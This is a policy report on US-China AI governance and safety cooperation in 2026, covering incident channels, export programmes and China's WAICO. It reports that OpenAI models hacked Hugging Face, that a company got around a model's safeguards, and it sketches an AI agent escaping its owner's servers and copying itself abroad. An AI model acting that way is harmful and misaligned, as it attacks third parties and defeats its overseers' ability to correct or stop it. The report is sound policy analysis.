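# International AI governance in the United States and China, and the obstacles to cooperation on AI safety

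## The risks that cross borders and the kinds of agreement that could address them

International AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions through which governments try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence beyond their own borders. The United States and China dominate it because their companies make the most capable systems, and each is the other's main rival. The United States uses export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or services abroad, to limit China's ability to buy advanced AI chips or access to them. China is building up its own chip industry, and in July 2026 it launched an international AI organization. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI, and in September they agreed to create a line for warning each other of AI incidents. They have set no binding limit on what either may build.

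Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, unlike systems built for one use, such as reading X-rays. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. General-purpose models are hard to govern because a model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner to repair can also help a thief exploit it. Abilities also spread easily. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model so that it acquires some of its abilities.

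Official US statements on AI are easy to misread because, since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the same set of talks, which the White House calls an "SI Dialogue" and China calls an "AI Dialogue".

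### Four shared dangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. The US and Chinese governments also discuss military accidents, which have no separate chapter in the report.

An AI-assisted cyberattack has already involved both countries. In the summer of 2026, models belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team then fought the attack with an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).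 American officials also complain about Chinese models. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

For biological weapons, the example has to be hypothetical. Someone could download an open-weight model that a company published in one country and use its advice to make a pathogen in a second, and airline passengers could then spread the infection to other countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and says a major AI-enabled attack could be months or years away. Failing to rule out a high risk is weaker evidence than demonstrating one, but these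 developers could previously rule it out.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) gets out of a company's computers in California and copies itself onto rented servers in Guangdong. The company knows what the program is but can't reach the servers, and the Chinese authorities who can reach them don't know what is on them. Either side would need to hear from the other quickly to stop the agent.

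Part of the military danger is that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. During a tense week in the Taiwan Strait, for example, a faulty autonomous drone might cross into the other side's airspace, or a program meant to probe friendly networks might enter a foreign command system. The officers who detect it would have minutes to decide whether it is a malfunction or the start of an attack. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent as AI becomes more autonomous and opaque. The remedy depends on people on both sides being able to reach each other, but such contact has not been guaranteed. The two militaries had to resume their dialogue after President Joe Biden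 met President Xi Jinping in November 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

Both governments like the phrase "human control", which covers two of these dangers. It can mean that people are able to shut down a runaway system, or that a person approves a strike. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, but mentions no military agreement.

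The two governments may not rank the dangers alike. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as the May summit began, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists with AI-designed weapons because its fears centre on the American state. He called the idea half-baked. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at Biden's National Security Council, disagreed. He argued that the Communist Party plans obsessively for catastrophe and is relatively calm because of its assumptions about what AI can add to existing weapons, which may be changing. New evidence about what models can do would shift the Chinese position if Gewirtz is right, and much less if Sheehan is.

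### What an arrangement could look like

Arrangements differ mainly in how much each side has to reveal and how much it has to trust the other. Parallel national rules require almost no disclosure or trust, because each government regulates its own companies and promises the other nothing. If both happen to require biological-risk tests before a model's release, both populations are safer. Trump took a public position close to this before the September summit, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The weakness of this approach is that the two countries' rules may not match. According to Sheehan, Chinese developers have heavy regulatory duties but do little testing for extreme risks, while American developers have historically had few duties and test voluntarily.

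Talks come next. They commit participants only to attending, but they can help them agree on what terms mean and learn who is responsible for what on the other side.

The incident channel of September 2026 is meant to be a notification line, which obliges each government to tell the other when something has gone badly wrong. It is also a typical confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting what anyone may build. Its value depends on details that the governments had not made public by mid-November, including who staffs the line and what follows an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each government also has a motive not to report its own incidents, because they would be embarrassing. Sheehan said he had very low expectations that the two would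 call each other as soon as trouble started.

Sheehan would focus on technical exchanges about how to test models for dangerous abilities. The natural American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A good test for a dangerous ability also reveals something about how to build it, so Sheehan would share only fairly high-level information.

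An international body can include countries that build no frontier models but are affected by them. China's candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The most demanding form of agreement is a treaty in which the parties accept both binding limits and verification, meaning ways to check that the others are complying. The treaty's success then depends on how likely cheating is to be detected. Xiao and colleagues, who favour cooperation, count verification and the lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to further progress on nuclear weapons and AI.

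People disagree about the order in which to take these steps. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then to build verification, and then a global alert system. The United States and China began with the alert line, possibly because it requires no inspectors.

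Only official talks between governments, known as Track 1, can commit a state. The first session of the 2026 dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials and companies, who can propose ideas without binding anyone to them. Track 1.5 mixes the two. Unofficial talks have been steadier than official ones. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds since October 2019. The governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years after May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

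### Why two rivals may fail to agree when both would gain

Suppose each country can either limit its most dangerous AI development or race ahead. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

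The numbers are invented, but *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, describes the same four outcomes for autonomous weapons. If both sides limit these weapons, they keep rough military parity. If both race to build them, they end up in an expensive and dangerous arms race. If only one side races, it gains a decisive edge and leaves the other exposed.

If China limits, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by limiting. Racing is better either way, and the same holds for China. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both limited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Goodwill doesn't solve it, because even a government that fully expects the other to keep its promise does better by breaking its own.

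The picture changes if racing is dangerous to the racer. Let racing by even one side carry a chance *q* of a catastrophe that costs both countries 10. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 10*q*. Mutual limits are worth 3, with no such risk. Limiting is the better reply to a partner who limits when

3 > 4 − 10*q*, that is, when *q* > 10%.

Above that threshold, neither side gains by breaking a working agreement. But reaching one requires trust, because if one side races, the catastrophe may happen even if the other holds back. Assuming the chance of catastrophe is still *q* when both race, a side whose rival is racing gets 2 − 10*q* by racing and 1 − 10*q* by holding back, so it does better by racing too. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both sides hold back or that both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence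 better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

Let *p* be the probability, as one government judges it, that the other will keep the limits. Comparing the four outcomes shows that limiting is better than racing when *p* × *q* exceeds 10%. If *q* is 20%, each side must think the other is more likely than not to comply. If *q* is 12.5%, it must be more than 80% confident. If *q* is 10%, the two choices are equal even if each side is certain the other will comply. Trust and danger can therefore partly substitute for each other, and anything that raises *p*, such as inspections or a record of honest warnings, makes an agreement possible at lower levels of danger.

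All this assumes that the two governments agree about *q*, but they may not, and one sceptical government is enough to prevent a bargain. Suppose Washington puts *q* at 5% and Beijing puts it at 20%. For Washington, racing alone is worth 3.5, so it races. Beijing would have kept a bargain, but it can see that Washington won't, so it races too. The public record doesn't show what either government believes. Bessent said in June that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), which suggests that he worries more about being left behind than about a shared accident. In September, China's foreign ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned of "fear-mongering" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Neither sounds like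 a government that puts *q* far above 10%, though governments have reasons not to say so publicly.

The payoffs may also be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that a race to superintelligence is inevitable and finds that, so far, only Washington appears to promote the idea. If China is not racing to build superintelligence, the American fear of ending up with a payoff of 1 is misplaced.

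The table omits companies and third countries. Companies build the models and have their own payoffs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, though no government had ordered it to. A company could also speed up against its government's wishes. Third countries matter because they host data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, and because some of them see safety rules as a way to keep them out. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A limit that binds only the United States and China leaves both unsure who else is racing to develop AI.

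### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

The AI incident channel and the plan for an agreement on military crisis communications both date from the September 2026 summit, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) covered.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet; the two militaries are to resume dialogue | Carnegie Endowment |
| May 2024 | The two governments hold their first talks on AI, in Geneva | Xiao and colleagues |
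| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that nuclear weapons should stay under human control | Xiao and colleagues |
| 2025 | After the leaders meet in Busan, both sides say they will pursue cooperation on AI | Xiao and colleagues |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits China; the governments agree to open a dialogue on AI | *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* |
| July 2026 | China launches WAICO with 29 countries | Roytburg |
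| September 2026 | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng meet in New York, where the first session of the dialogue takes place | Roytburg |
| 26 September 2026 | Both governments announce the AI incident channel and a further round of dialogue for November | ABC News |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department tightens limits on China's access to AI chips, including rented computing abroad | AsiaOne |
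| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an understanding on humans in military decisions | AsiaOne |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | AsiaOne |

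## The United States: exporting American AI and rejecting global rules

Under President Biden, the United States tried to influence AI abroad by setting an example at home and organising its allies. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven leading AI companies to make a non-binding promise to test their models before release. An executive order that October required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which joined an international network with its counterparts in allied countries. The institute also signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

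Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and three days later told his advisers to write a plan for American "dominance" in AI. The institute continued under a new name, CAISI. The new administration still wanted to influence how other countries use AI, but mainly by selling them American technology.

### The international part of the AI Action Plan

The White House published its *AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The third and last part, which deals with the rest of the world, sets the goal of turning the American lead in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance" while keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on it. Two of its seven headings concern controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, three cover relations with foreign governments, and the other two cover biosecurity and the testing of frontier models.

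The plan's section "Export American AI to Allies and Partners" calls for packages of hardware, models, software and standards that would displace rival nations' products, according to *America's AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. A health ministry that builds its records system on American chips and models, for example, would find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones later, so an early sale makes future sales more likely. Supporters expect the exports to spread American rules too. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that American "usage and development standards" will travel abroad with the technology.

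The only heading in the administration's plan that mentions governance is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the administration complains that China interferes in the regulations and "codes of conduct" that bodies such as the United Nations propose, and that these proposals run counter to "American values". The plan directs American diplomats to argue within these bodies for approaches that favour innovation. Still, Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* points out that the plan hardly uses the word "governance" except when discussing how to counter China.

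"Align Protection Measures Globally" concerns other countries' export controls. If a Dutch or Japanese company may sell China a machine that an American company may not, the American company loses the sale and China still gets the machine. The administration therefore wants allies to copy its controls, and the plan mentions secondary tariffs as one way to compel them. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticises this as pressure on allies "under threat of penalty" and observes that the plan treats partners mostly as potential customers or obstacles. The Commerce Department has since made a similar threat. In its November 2026 chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security promises to look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists import restrictions among the possible consequences.

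These clauses are hard to combine because the United States is asking the same governments to depend on its technology and to accept penalties if they depart from its policy.

### How the exports programme works

Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day the plan came out. It tells the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, meaning everything a foreign customer needs to run AI, from chips to applications. The department opened the first call for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order.

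Any group of companies can apply if an American company leads it. The lead company must have its main place of business in the United States and can't be the subsidiary of a foreign parent. Foreign companies may join as ordinary members, but nobody in the group may come from, or belong to an owner from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The ban extends to subcontractors and local partners. International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets these conditions for each layer of the package:

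| Layer | Examples | Main nationality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, cloud services | Normally at least 51% American content by value |
| Data | Data pipelines, labelling | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner normally at least 51% American; none from a country of concern |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
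| Applications | Tools for health care, farming, government | No supplier from a country of concern |

The rule on models has two exceptions. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company installs, secures and supports it. The Commerce Secretary can also let a foreign company supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in packages for that company's home country. A French developer could then supply the model in a package for France but not for Morocco.

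Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the approved groups. Its package uses Salesforce's cloud system, the data-management product Informatica, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

Each group names the countries where it wants to sell and the foreign competitors it expects there, but it doesn't need to have a buyer. Commerce officials check that the application is complete and then consult the State, Energy and War (formerly Defense) Departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Commerce Secretary makes the final decision on whether the package serves the national interest, without a fixed scoring formula. Commerce promised to check each application within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that.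 A group that submitted a complete application on the last day, 30 June, should have heard by late September, but Commerce didn't name the first groups until 16 November.

An approved package gets help from American diplomats, priority in export licensing and referrals to government lenders. A committee under the Secretary of State coordinates the finance. The order lists loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which would pay out if, say, a foreign government seized a data centre. Approval does not guarantee a licence or a loan. The order creates no new fund, and each lender applies its own standards.

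American companies submitted 78 applications to take part, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times what officials had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The Commerce Department approved 33 in the first round and was due to start taking applications on 30 November for help with individual deals that don't cover every layer.

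Evidence of foreign demand is thinner. The 33 packages are on a "menu" that American diplomats will show to buyers, and Stan mentions no completed sale. The Commerce Department did approve a large export to Qatar that month, but apparently outside the exports programme. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement between the two governments and doesn't mention the programme. It promises licences for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two thirds of them for data centres that American companies run in Qatar and the rest for Qatar's national AI company.

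Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway, so even a long list of sales wouldn't prove that it works. The useful measure would be the number of customers who bought American technology but would otherwise have bought Chinese technology. The call for proposals favours markets where American help could change a buyer's decision, but officials may approve a package for any country.

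### The embargo on Anthropic's models

While companies were still preparing their applications, the administration gave foreign customers a reason to hesitate. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, the day applications to the exports programme closed, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

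Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said that the exports strategy was evidently "no longer relevant" to the people making decisions. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that the White House defended the embargo as a balance between innovation and national security, and that the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer suggested it could be a one-off. The number of applications supports Hoefer's view where sellers are concerned, but they had little to lose by applying. A foreign hospital or bank that built its systems on one of these models could have lost those systems overnight.

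Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the embargo "another wake-up call". In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares it to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The leaks led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and distrust remained after years of efforts to repair it. Kerry also counts 46 governments that are funding about 135 projects to build AI under national control. The 18-day embargo can't have caused all of these projects, and Kerry acknowledges that it strengthened a trend that was already under way.

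While the embargo was still in force, Lutnick proposed to the G7 that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the newest models. *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says allied cooperation may be the only realistic solution but warns that access would become a privilege, which is roughly what the governments building their own AI fear.

### Dialogue without "global governance"

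Within a week of Trump rejecting a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations, the White House announced the incident channel with China. Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the United States was committed to diplomacy but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

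Kratsios does not define "global governance" in his post. The term presumably excludes talks, an alert line and exchanges about testing, since none of these gives either government authority over the other. It clearly includes an international body with power over American companies. A treaty between only the United States and China is harder to classify, because it wouldn't be global but would require someone to check what American laboratories were doing.

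The word "drift" may matter most, because Kratsios seems to regard gradual movement toward binding limits as the danger. People who want such limits often propose to begin with small steps and build trust, as Amodei did at the Security Council. An American negotiator who follows Kratsios's condition would have to judge each modest proposal partly by what it might lead to.

Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes China, not to govern AI. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026, which gives it unusual influence over what the leaders discuss in Miami in December.

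### The reasons and the objections

The administration's main economic argument is that rules would slow American companies down. In the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". On the day of the September summit, Trump argued for unfettered development to keep the American edge, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The concern about cost is reasonable because, as Roytburg notes, even the testing and verification that Amodei and Altman propose would be easiest for a few rich companies to afford.

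Safety researchers object that waiting is also risky. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, reported in July that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel warned that by the time the evidence of harm is clear, it may be too late to act. It deliberately recommended no policies, so its findings don't settle what governments should do, but they weaken the case for postponing all action. The argument that rules hinder innovation is also much stronger against broad licensing than against a narrow agreement such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would hardly burden ordinary developers.

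The second argument is that sovereignty means Americans should decide the rules for American companies. At a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios offered other countries something similar, proposing partnerships to help them achieve "strategic autonomy". But a country whose public services run on American models has limited autonomy if Washington can turn them off, and in June Washington showed that it might. National control also does little about dangers that cross borders, since American rules don't bind developers elsewhere.

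The fear of Chinese influence has some basis. Besides founding WAICO, China is active in existing international bodies. Tanner and colleagues report that at a UN agency's summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool the world's methods for evaluating AI models. Designing such tests gives a country a say in what counts as safe. Even the Atlantic Council, which dislikes much of the plan, welcomes the aim of countering China in these bodies. But the United States can't counter China there without putting in effort. When all 193 UN members met that same month to discuss AI governance, it sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office.

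The administration would reply that it works through its own groups. The State Department leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its second summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in endorsing a "pro-growth" approach to AI. Kerry supports Pax Silica but would add joint reviews of leading models through the network of safety institutes, so that allies can judge American AI for themselves.

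The exports programme could help spread safety standards if they were included with the products, but as it stands, they mostly wouldn't be. The call for proposals covers privacy and cybersecurity, which protect a system from theft and hacking, but its selection criteria don't mention tests for biological misuse or loss of control. A country could therefore buy a complete American package without learning whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

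### Who speaks for Washington

China negotiates with the Treasury, but other parts of the US government control much of what an agreement would need. Bessent proposed the alert line to China in the same week as Trump's UN speech. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match. The two can be reconciled, since an alert line imposes no controls on anyone. It is less clear how far Bessent could go before Kratsios or Trump decided that the talks had drifted toward global rules.

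The Treasury also lacks the experts it would need for the exchange on testing that Bessent expects. Those experts work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, which only have to consult CAISI's parent agency.

One Commerce Department agency promotes exports and another restricts them. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the department named its 33 export groups and tightened its controls on chip exports. Looser controls had been among Xi's main requests in September. The timing could have been a deliberate show of strength or a failure to coordinate, and Chinese officials would have had to guess which.

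White House policy has also changed quickly. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes a month of "zigs and zags" before the embargo. By Kerry's account, the administration went in a few weeks from opposing any AI regulation, to a voluntary review of new models, to barring foreigners from the most advanced ones. The Pentagon had meanwhile blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier. In November, Stan noted reports that the government was about to name Anthropic a national champion.

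Congress can limit what a president agrees to or offers in negotiations. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. If Congress wrote export controls into law, a president could no longer offer to relax them in exchange for something from China. O'Bagy, of the technology industry group TechNet, urges legislators to give the Commerce Department more money to enforce existing rules instead of adding new mandates. Industry has its own reasons to prefer that, but following the advice would also leave the president more to bargain with.

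For a negotiating partner, all this lowers *p*, the probability that the other side will keep its promises. Even if Bessent is sincere, Beijing would still have to consider whether the Commerce Department will act consistently with what he agrees to and whether the next president will keep to it. Trump cancelled Biden's main AI order within a day of taking office. A cautious Chinese negotiator would therefore prefer arrangements that would do China little harm if Washington changed its mind, such as an alert line. A limit on training frontier models would be much riskier.

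## China: the Global AI Governance Initiative and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has kept adding to the same AI policy, while the United States replaced one policy with another. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The World AI Conference, which China holds every year in Shanghai, released an action plan in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI policy at China's foreign ministry, lists WAICO among the steps China has taken to carry out the Initiative, along with a UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills (Sun, 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*).

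### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had restricted China's access to AI chips a year earlier and had tightened the limits the day before. Several clauses are clearly directed at those controls, including ones that oppose exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain.

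| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system | Help developing countries with infrastructure and skills |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey the laws of the countries they sell to; nobody uses AI to interfere in another country's affairs | Respect for sovereignty is a guiding principle |
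| Open source | Share knowledge and offer AI technology on open-source terms | Add a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source developers |
| Safety testing | Test systems according to their level of risk; keep AI under human control | Build shared testing platforms whose results other countries accept; share information about threats |
| The UN's role | Discuss, within the UN, an international institution to govern AI | Launch the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI quickly |

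China, the main target of American chip controls, has a strong interest in the principle of equal access. If every country has the same right to AI whatever its politics, those controls are an injustice as well as a commercial obstacle. But the principle also appeals to governments that have no dispute with the United States and can't afford the technology.

Sovereignty in the Initiative includes both a country's right to build its own AI systems and its government's control over what AI tells its citizens. For example, an American company that sold a chatbot in a country where insulting the king is a crime would have to make the chatbot comply with that law. Sun applies the idea to culture, arguing that AI should not reflect only the civilization of one region or country.

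The promise of open source may be less firm than it looks. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of first-hand accounts from the Asia Society, cite press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. But the heads of Chinese AI companies told them that the government had not pressed the companies to stop releasing open weights.

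On safety, the Action Plan goes well beyond the Initiative. Its 13 proposals include emergency response, ways to trace misuse and more research on interpreting what models do, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety. Mutual recognition of tests would be especially useful to small countries. If a model had passed a test for biological misuse in Shanghai, regulators in Jakarta could rely on the result without building their own laboratory, provided they had reason to trust the people who ran the test.

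Nobody is clearly responsible for any of this work. The conference issued the plan under its own name, and Concordia AI points out that the plan does not assign the work to any government agency. At the 2026 conference, China's main economic planning agency released another action plan, which covers eight areas including computing, open ecosystems and "security governance", according to Tanner and colleagues.

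### What WAICO is for

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, proposed the organization at the 2025 conference. Chinese state media said at the time that its goals were to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and coordinate governance. That autumn, Xi promoted the idea at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, as a way to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025).

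Under the agreement of 16 July 2026, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its members undertake to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) puts it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, gives more detail. It lists three objectives:

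- wider international cooperation on AI
- more access to AI technologies and services
- "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI

The main functions on the same list are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open source.

Catastrophic risk has at most a small place in the mandate. The safety objective is broad enough to cover anything from a biased hiring program to an AI agent that escapes its owner's control, and none of the listed functions mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The ministry's more recent statements also emphasise development. According to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, and he named no particular danger.

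If the organization addresses serious risks, it will most likely do so through its work on standards. Members could agree on a common test for whether a model helps people make pathogens, but they could also spend years on standards for file formats and translation software.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not describe WAICO's governing organs, voting rules, funding or the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. These provisions matter more than the organization's aims. If each member has one vote, African and Asian governments could outvote China. If votes depend on financial contributions, or if every decision needs consensus, China could block any decision it opposed. China has used weighted votes before, at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it launched a decade ago. It holds just over a quarter of the votes there, enough to block the most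 important decisions. If China pays for most of WAICO's budget and staff, it will have great influence under any voting rule.

The rules for joining seem relaxed so far. Governments that missed the July ceremony have signed since, and China counts them as founding members too.

Xi called WAICO's establishment an "important milestone" in the history of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organization was still at an early stage in November. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026), and Guo said China was the first country to do so. Guo also spoke of the "preparatory process" and of getting the organization to operate as a real entity, which suggests it was not yet doing so.

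### Who joined and who stayed away

The 29 original signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The Asian signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The African signatories include Ethiopia, Cameroon and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* (2026), South Africa.

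Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, Guo put the total at 38.

WAICO has made a weaker start than the infrastructure bank, with neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy as a member. Britain, France and Germany joined the bank as founding members even though Washington had urged its allies to stay out. Many governments also came to Shanghai without signing. Officials from 102 countries and international organizations attended the 2026 conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

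WAICO members can still work with the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Belonging to both groups makes sense for a middle-sized country that wants chips from the United States and training from China.

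### Service, complement or rival

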